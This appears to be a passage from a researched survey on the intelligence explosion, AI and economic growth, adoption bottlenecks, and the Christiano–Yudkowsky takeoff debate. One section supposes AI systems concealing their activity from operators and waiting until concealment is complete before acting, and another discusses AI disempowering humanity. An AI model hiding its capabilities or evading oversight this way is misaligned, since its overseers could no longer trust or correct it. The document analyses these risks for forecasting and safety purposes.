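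Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the effects of full automation, using a median return of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The simulations start with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden held compute constant and guessed that this AI would at first make software progress about eight times as fast. More than three years of AI progress took place within one year in about 60 per cent of the simulations, and more than ten years of progress did in about 20 per cent.

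Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little trust in its exact numbers. The largest unknown is how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. They allowed for anything from a million times better to ten thousand trillion times better.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a simpler calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and assumed full automation without bottlenecks. In their calculation, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

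That date seems early for two reasons. First, the average λ in the calculation is 1.4, above the usual maximum of 1, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. With λ at 1 and the same return, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months. Second, the ninth doubling in the original version takes only about two weeks, while training a new model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility but do not know how far it could go. Ord considers this question of generation time decisive.

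*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), the newest estimate, separates two kinds of progress that the other estimates combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of compute over more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above one on both capability and efficiency.

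For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks behind them. He calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people, and got a return of 3.45. For efficiency the return was only 1.07, because efficiency had grown barely faster than the staff of AI companies. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in published studies, and progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli says this figure summarises the spread of the evidence and is not the probability of an explosion. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

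### Whether experiments run short of compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share today's machines, most of them might spend their time waiting to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and compute, which describes how strongly companies shift from one to the other when relative prices change. Additional researchers can replace scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

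Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies moved heavily towards compute, which gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. But researchers may learn little from an experiment unless it is close in size to the leading models, and those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

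The data are too limited to choose between these results. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training. Their estimates could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed over time, but would hold if it were constant at some other value. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the one-third figure is itself in doubt.

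Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of compute can support more experiments. This helps only if experiments can stay the same size. The same algorithms also make the leading models larger, measured by what their compute achieves, so if experiments must keep pace with those models, the number of useful experiments doesn't change. Researchers would then need to get better at predicting how large models will perform from small tests. Developers already do this to some extent. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on compute as mixed.

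Compute may also matter because some algorithms show their value only in large models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from small models. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a factor of ten.

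Much of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, was about eightfold at a modest level of quality and 29-fold at a higher one. At the scale of 2023, they project a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and training data. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress they could explain. The projection extends far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of a leading model's.

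If this is right, past progress in algorithms depended partly on growing compute, and it would slow if compute stopped growing. The calibration would also be weaker, because the factor of 6.5 assumes that efficiency is as good as compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help until they outrun the available compute and then add nothing. But they point out that researchers may have found algorithms for large machines because they expected to have them. An AI system with a fixed amount of compute might look for different algorithms.

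### Growth spurts and easily checked tasks

The feedback can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the compute that process needs to a tenth raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Cutting it to a hundredth still gives less than a twofold gain, because the other process now uses almost all the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a *growth spurt* and think spurts are likely. The feedback also weakens when a process nears its natural limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can never become more than twice as fast on that chip. On a graph, the start of a growth spurt would look just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

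AI is most likely to help where results are quick and easy to check. A program can confirm within minutes that new code runs faster, but the value of a new model design may become clear only after a long and expensive training run. AI could therefore improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and tuning algorithms, but slowly at work that has no quick test. In that case the feedback loop might sustain itself without much effect on the wider economy.

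In July 2026, METR tested an AI agent on a task of this kind. People compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent of speed costs them about $2,500 in labour. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but it had almost stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one problem, but it fits a pattern that Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare to apple-picking, in which agents quickly take the low fruit and gain little from searching further.

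### What the companies measure

The companies' own figures mostly show how much of the work AI does. Anthropic divides its model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work that it completes on its own with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work in this category rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AI at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings of individual tasks.

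If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or lower, if people spend much of the time they save on checking the AI's work.

Other company figures are hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and that the number of lines each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The extra lines could reflect longer programs rather than more research. A closer measure is how well AI chooses what to do next. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for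 the Claude models of 2025. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### What researchers expect

Some of the public disagreement comes from different uses of the same words. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that AI was advancing much faster because of its growing ability to build its successors. He called this recursive self-improvement and said that "it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". Cunningham and colleagues conclude that there is no self-sustaining acceleration yet, which doesn't contradict him, because AI can speed up AI research considerably while progress still depends on more chips and more people every year.

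The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close. They base their case for urgent preparation as much on the stakes as on the likelihood of an explosion, and they describe the evidence as preliminary and in places indirect. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Conitzer went further and argued that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

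Sceptics mostly accept that the feedback exists but doubt that it would last. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett don't expect a software explosion to improve algorithms more than tenfold, which is about two years of progress at the recent rate of a threefold gain each year. Davidson and Houlden expect such an explosion to continue through at least several tenfold improvements.

Forecasts also differ because they concern different events. In a small METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute, which combines compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. People with strong records in forecasting contests gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system might build its successor no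 faster than people do now.

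## How bottlenecks slow and smooth growth

AI research could speed itself up without making the wider economy grow much faster. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. American income per head kept growing at close to 2 per cent a year over that period. The usual explanation is that computers do only some of the work that goes into a product, and the rest has improved slowly.

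### Complementary tasks and Baumol's cost disease

Two tasks are *complementary* when doing more of one is of little use without more of the other. A faster oven does little for a restaurant with too few waiters to carry the plates. In a theory by Michael Kremer (1993), the weakest part of a process limits the value of the whole. Jones calls such parts *weak links*. Kremer's theory was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring.

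The elasticity of substitution measures how well one task can replace another, just as it measured how well researchers can replace compute in AI companies. If it is below one, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if some tasks produce unlimited output.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how slowly improving tasks affect prices. A string quartet needs the same four players for half an hour as it did 200 years ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with other wages or they will leave the profession, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this rise in the relative cost of slowly improving work *Baumol's cost disease*. Such work then takes up a growing share of spending.

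Suppose that spending is initially split equally between goods and services, the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and the same people and machines stay in each sector. If goods production improves a hundredfold and services don't improve at all, total output slightly less than doubles, and the share of spending on goods falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. A further tenfold improvement in goods production then raises total output by less than 1 per cent. One technology can therefore improve suddenly while total output grows smoothly, and each successive jump of the same proportion raises output by less.

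Computers seem to fit this pattern. The number of transistors on a chip grew 50 million-fold over roughly fifty years. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income paid to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent.

### What happens when tasks become free

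Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the extreme case in which machines do some tasks instantly and at no cost:

total output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of all costs spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at one half, the exponent is 1, so output is divided by the share of tasks that remain. The formula assumes that no workers move from the automated tasks to the others. If all those workers move and are equally good at every task, the model implies that the gains are squared.

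| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Bottlenecks hold growth back for a long time and can then make its last stretch abrupt. Suppose workers stay put and one more percentage point of tasks is fully automated each year. Output then equals 100 divided by the number of years left until every task is automated. It grows by 1 per cent in the first year and doubles in the second-last, even though automation proceeds at a constant pace.

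The abrupt ending depends on how quickly people automate the last tasks. If they automate the same proportion of the remaining tasks each year, instead of the same number, output grows exponentially and some tasks always remain. If that proportion is 2 per cent, output also grows by about 2 per cent a year. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, so the share left to people halved about every 40 years. Growth can therefore stay steady as automation continues, but steady growth doesn't guarantee that people will automate the last tasks at the same rate.

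The elasticity matters as much as the number of tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of one half. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they put at a third of output. This would raise output by about 19 per cent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, 50 per cent at one half and 240 per cent at three quarters. At an elasticity of one, the gain would be infinite.

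They chose 0.3 because most estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital (machines, buildings and software) lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower. All those estimates come from economies in which machines could do only part of the work, so they are weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do all of it.

Weak links may not delay harm the way they delay growth. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can damage a whole chain. For example, an attacker with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could hack the financial system long before AI had automated enough of the economy to raise its growth rate. People watching output figures would see smooth growth and get no warning of such an attack.

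### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

Jones and Tonetti first asked how much past growth came from automation. To estimate when machines took over each task, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in an industry and judge how far each was automated in various years. They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Better machines raised productivity mainly because businesses kept using them for more of the work. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even with machines improving at their historical rate.

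Jones and Tonetti themselves call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation heroic. If the true pace was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people across the whole business sector shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future contain a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one scenario, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical rate. Growth in income per head rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth. They ran three versions of this scenario, in which all tasks are eventually automated, 3 per cent of tasks are never automated, or the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The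 three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years and then separate dramatically, so no one could tell from growth figures in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

When the human share shrinks without reaching zero, growth eventually settles at

growth = Φ × population growth/(1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 and population growth at 1 per cent, which gives 19 per cent a year. At 0.9 the result would be 9 per cent, and above 1 growth would explode. Their data cannot settle Φ that precisely. The slow scenario is therefore a fairly firm statement about the next few decades of the model and a very loose one about the far future.

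In the other scenario, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Φ is then about 2, and growth rises from 4.2 per cent a year at the start to 6.1 per cent in 2030 and 9.6 per cent in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gave higher figures of 4.7, 7.3 and 13 per cent. He concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly". The simulation begins in 2020, but the American economy has since grown by far less than 4 per cent a year per head. The scenario illustrates the effects of an economy-wide computer revolution and does not forecast when they would happen.

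If a few tasks can never be automated, fast growth is temporary. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks made up 5 per cent of costs and everything else became free, output would rise about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. That rate is set at 0.5 per cent a year in the model, well below today's growth.

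### The case for explosive growth

Economists who take explosive growth seriously mostly start from the final stage of this process, when machines can do everything. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define it as growth of more than 30 per cent a year. They think it is about as likely as not that widespread automation followed by such growth will happen this century.

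One of their arguments combines better technology with a growing stock of machines. They put the return to research across the American economy at only 0.32, which is too low for research alone to sustain an acceleration. But if machines can replace workers, higher output also pays for more machines. Growth then accelerates as long as doubling the number of machines raises output by at least 60 per cent.

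Their second argument does not rely on new ideas to speed up growth. They use the price of AI hardware and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power to calculate that a digital worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20 per cent of its output could add workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. This assumes that the software is as efficient as a brain and that the digital worker can do everything an average American worker does. They add that even rapid but incomplete automation could raise output enough for a short burst of explosive growth.

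In Trammell and Korinek's model of machines that build more machines, growth becomes super-exponential if the number each machine can build in a year keeps rising. They also point out that automation doesn't require a sudden advance in AI. As long as someone can build a machine to do a given job at some price, rising wages will eventually make the machine worth buying. This weakens the argument from weak links, because the tasks that hold everything else back are also the ones inventors gain most from automating.

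Land and raw materials would still be scarce, but Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income and that humanity uses less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. In their model with a fixed supply of land, growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. With progress at 1 per cent a year, the economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year if capital receives a third of income, and by 20 per cent if it receives 95 per cent. If resources prove much harder to replace than this model assumes, their scarcity would eventually stop growth, as it would in any economy.

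The two camps agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last tasks are automated, and Erdil and Besiroglu also list production bottlenecks among the reasons to doubt an explosion. The camps differ mainly over when machines will be able to do nearly everything. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

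Most forecasters expect AI to raise economic growth modestly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was that American output would grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in official and private forecasts. The experts expected about 4 per cent if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so further evidence of rapid progress in AI may not make their forecasts converge.

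The lowest prominent estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who put the gain at about 0.07 percentage points a year. According to the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*, he multiplied together the share of jobs AI affects, the fraction of tasks in those jobs it can do, and the productivity gain on each task. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points, ten times as much. Anton Korinek considers Acemoglu's figure a reasonable description of the AI of 2024. It is less useful as a forecast, because the fraction of tasks AI can do has changed.

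### Adoption as a second brake

A task that AI can do well remains a bottleneck until somebody lets AI do it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. They argue that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and work around many small motors.

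Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the writer Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast because professionals such as doctors and programmers used chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. Both accounts can be right about different things, since an employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital needs much longer to change who signs off on a diagnosis.

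The US Census Bureau's surveys show firms adopting AI steadily rather than suddenly. About 18 per cent used it in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, which Chen (2026) uses for AI in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. If such a curve ran through the two Census figures and levelled off at 100 per cent, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029 and 90 per cent by about 2035. Two points can't determine a curve, so these dates only indicate the current pace. The surveys also count a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

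In a study of software developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Besides writing code, people must decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and these other tasks is one half, the two figures would be consistent with coding making up about 36 per cent of the cost of a release. Even free and instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, unless programmers moved to the other tasks. This calculation uses the largest rise in coding activity, and some of the extra code may have been worth little. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar bottlenecks in AI research.

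Whole occupations can resist automation for the same reason. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many things they do besides reading scans. He thinks drivers are more exposed because a self-driving car does their whole job. But even self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop, counting from a well-known race for them in 2005.

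Slow adoption spreads a sudden advance over many years. If businesses took 20 years to realise the 19 per cent gain from free cognitive work, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth during that time and nothing afterwards. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares technologies with this one-time effect to the light bulb, which raised output permanently but raised growth only while people were still installing it. A technology that also speeds up invention could raise growth for longer. Economic data cannot yet show which kind of technology AI is. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in the data.

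### What would release the brakes

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies most strongly to existing organisations. An established insurer has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and persuade managers to give up their departments. A new insurer run entirely by AI would have nothing to reorganise, and if it were much cheaper, it could take customers from the old one. The early signs would be companies with very few employees gaining large market shares. These companies would hardly show up in the Census figures, because each would count as one more firm that uses AI. They would still have to deal with courts, suppliers and customers that work at a human pace, but this would slow them less as more of their suppliers and customers became automated.

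Existing firms could also move quickly if they didn't have to reorganise to use AI. Today a firm has to connect an AI system to its data, check its output and decide who is liable for mistakes, all of which Chen lists as causes of delay. An AI that could read the same documents, use the same software and answer the same emails as a new employee would remove much of that work. Adopting it would be more like hiring a person than rebuilding a factory, and a firm could add a thousand such AIs at once. Concerns about trust and liability would remain, particularly where mistakes can kill people.

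Fast adoption could then lead to more adoption. In Chen's model, firms that replace workers leave people with less wage income to spend. Other firms lose sales and cut costs by replacing their own workers. If this happens faster than new jobs appear, the share of income that goes to workers collapses. Chen calls the model a stress test rather than a forecast, and apart from this feedback, adoption follows a fixed curve. Even so, the model describes a case where output per worker soars while total spending falls, so rapid automation need not produce rapid growth.

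The physical bottleneck would remain even if firms were automated or AI were easy to adopt. If cognitive work accounts for a third of output, the other two thirds still depends on things like manual labour, buildings and machines. Capable robots could do much of that work. If they could also mine the materials for more robots, then transport and assemble the parts, they would close Trammell and Korinek's loop, in which the stock of machines grows without human labour. The speed of that growth would then depend on how long a robot factory takes to build another robot factory.

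## Whether AI capability rises smoothly

If adoption is slow, a sudden advance in AI can show up gradually in economic statistics over many years, but the advance itself is still sudden. For anyone who has to oversee the most capable systems, whether capability rises smoothly matters more than whether economic output does. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether AI will pass through many intermediate levels of ability on its way past the human level or cover most of the distance in one step, and they now have several years of measurements to draw on.

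### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the missing ingredient

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. *Takeoff* usually means the period in which AI goes from modest influence to transforming the world. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, competing developers will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to build and almost as valuable. He turned this into a testable forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although a four-year doubling means growth of 19 per cent a year.

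In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comments on the essay passage by passage before the two men debate directly. He accepts that powerful systems have precursors but rejects the inference that similar designs have similar effects. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, but it produced hardly any power. AlphaGo contained few technical ideas that earlier AI lacked, yet it broke the trend in Go-playing strength. And nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

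Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships. If intelligence depends on an ingredient that AI still lacks, AI might improve for decades without it and then change completely once someone finds it.

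Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a very long time. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should pick up such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, whereas a company that cared about profit would have opened one sooner.

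Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear power plants either. Brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other humans were general enough to learn physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have made humans capable in many fields at once. AI developers could come across a similar change before weaker systems have spread through the economy.

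A reader's comment on *continuing the takeoffs debate* reduces much of the debate to two questions. The first is whether any simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If not, the ability appeared sharply as brains developed, and something similar might happen as developers train larger neural networks. If so, Christiano's reply depends on the second question, whether developers will keep finding and using every simple, powerful improvement. Competition gives them a reason to use the improvements they know about, but it can't guarantee that they find all of them in time.

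The evolutionary evidence is also hard to convert into a speed for AI progress. About seven million years of intermediate species separate chimpanzees from modern humans, including *Homo erectus*, which probably had language and spread over most of the Old World. Alexander scales 500 million years of animal evolution down to the history of AI since 1955, which shrinks those seven million years to about one. He calls the comparison very forced, but it shows how a transition with many intermediate stages could still be over within a year.

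Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about the feedback from AI improving AI. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at this to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky points to nuclear reactions, where a tiny difference in the multiplication factor determines whether the reaction grows or dies out. After 5,000 rounds, a factor of 1.001 multiplies the starting quantity by 148, while a factor of 0.999 leaves less than a hundredth of it. But a round in a reactor takes a small fraction of a second, whereas a new AI model takes months. Alexander adds that people and AI systems already share the work of AI research, so the human share can shrink gradually instead of vanishing at a threshold.

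### Why output is a poor test of the dispute

Christiano's forecast is about world output, which Yudkowsky thinks could stay on trend until AI suddenly destroys the world. Regulators might keep self-driving cars and other useful systems off the market for years. AI systems might also hide what they can do. A system that can conceal only 95 per cent of its activity from its operators has reason to wait until it can conceal all of it before acting, so a small gain in the ability to hide could produce a large change in behaviour.

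Christiano's forecast could be wrong even if capability rose as smoothly as he expects, because bottlenecks and slow adoption could hold output back until very late. A four-year doubling of output also would not rule out a sudden advance afterwards.

Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. After the debate, forecasters on the site Metaculus lowered their probability that he was right about the four-year doubling by about 4 points, to 69 per cent. The two men had trouble finding nearer events they disagreed about, because Yudkowsky also expects steady growth until shortly before the end. They eventually found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought an early AI victory there slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but this is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's wider view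 because the two forecasts differed only a little.

Christiano attributes AlphaGo's leap to a lack of interest in the field, which left gaps that nobody had bothered to fill. He expected fewer such leaps once investment in AI reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies now spend on that scale, so the progress of the past few years may be a fairer test of his argument than AlphaGo was. But according to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the main disagreement is about whether early human-level systems will get most of their improvement by moving further along the curves that existing systems follow, or whether a new kind of system will start on a much steeper curve. Smooth progress in existing systems can't settle this, because it provides little evidence about a kind of system that nobody has built.

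### What makes AI different from other technologies

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump around the arrival of human-level AI and checked whether the same reasoning would have led people to expect jumps in technologies that had none. One argument is that software is easy to copy, so the first human-level system could become millions of systems almost at once. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it can't easily create one. New audio player software can be copied just as easily, but it doesn't transform anything overnight because it replaces a slightly worse player already on the same machines.

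Another argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, which someone will discover all at once. The reviewers reply that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused jumps. A related suggestion is that a new technology can start at a high level. The first aeroplane, for example, was already 40 feet wide. The reviewers think this rarely happens with anything important, because people have usually made some progress towards an important goal by other means.

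Uneven skills are a more convincing explanation for narrow jumps. A self-driving car has to be good at every part of driving before regulators allow it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly, even if the cars had improved gradually. The reviewers object that the same should happen whenever one process replaces another, and that people can usually use a new technology alongside the old one before the new one takes over.

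None of the arguments persuaded the reviewers that a large jump in AI was more likely than the base rate for technologies, though they consider the question open. They called that base rate extremely low before they had finished their historical survey. The later estimate of roughly one technology in ten makes their conclusion less reassuring. But that estimate covers a jump at any point in a technology's history, and a jump just as AI reaches the human level is a more specific event.

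Several of the replies also assume Christiano's disputed premise. For a new system to replace something only slightly worse, somebody must already have built the slightly worse system. The review therefore shows that copying, simplicity and uneven skills aren't enough to establish a jump, but not that developers will fill every gap.

### Fast progress without a jump

Takeoff could be very fast even if Christiano is right about continuity. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times more effective compute than 20 per cent would, though he found anything from ten to 100 million times plausible.

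If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, crossing that gap would take eight years. A more detailed version of the model, in which people did all the research and ran into more bottlenecks, gave about twelve years. Letting AI help with the research as it improved cut this to about five. Davidson then ran the model with many combinations of inputs and got a median of about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5.

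*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses a model that assumes capability rises continuously with effective compute, so its results are not evidence that real progress will be continuous. They do show that continuous progress might still leave little time. Davidson gave a probability of about 15 per cent to a takeoff of under a year without any discontinuity, and about 25 per cent once he allowed for other possibilities. He described his probabilities as still in flux, and the model left out delays in training and deploying new systems.

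A lot depends on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first 20 per cent. The difference could be small because the tasks within a job depend on one another. A firm may need years to reorganise a job so that a machine can do a fifth of it, and an AI that can do the whole job might arrive before the firm has finished. The difference could also be large, because machines are often very good at some tasks and poor at others. Davidson suggests that people have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of them.

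Davidson separates the growth of capability from the growth of its effects. He expected AI that remained under human control to take about ten years to spread from 20 per cent of economic tasks to over 95 per cent. But he gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. His model has no jumps, but this possibility is a milder version of Yudkowsky's warning about output.

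*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind safety plan based on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. This assumption lets researchers test safety methods on each generation of systems and prepare for the abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale. The plan leaves even more powerful systems for later.

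The assumption does not limit progress per month or per year, so it allows for research many times faster than today's. For this reason, Shah and colleagues expect AI to take over part of safety research. They do rule out a single step from a chatbot to a system that makes all human work obsolete. If that happened, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

Their assumption is also about general capability. A particular ability, such as finding security flaws without help, could still appear suddenly while overall capability rose at its usual pace.

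### How steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task has several steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

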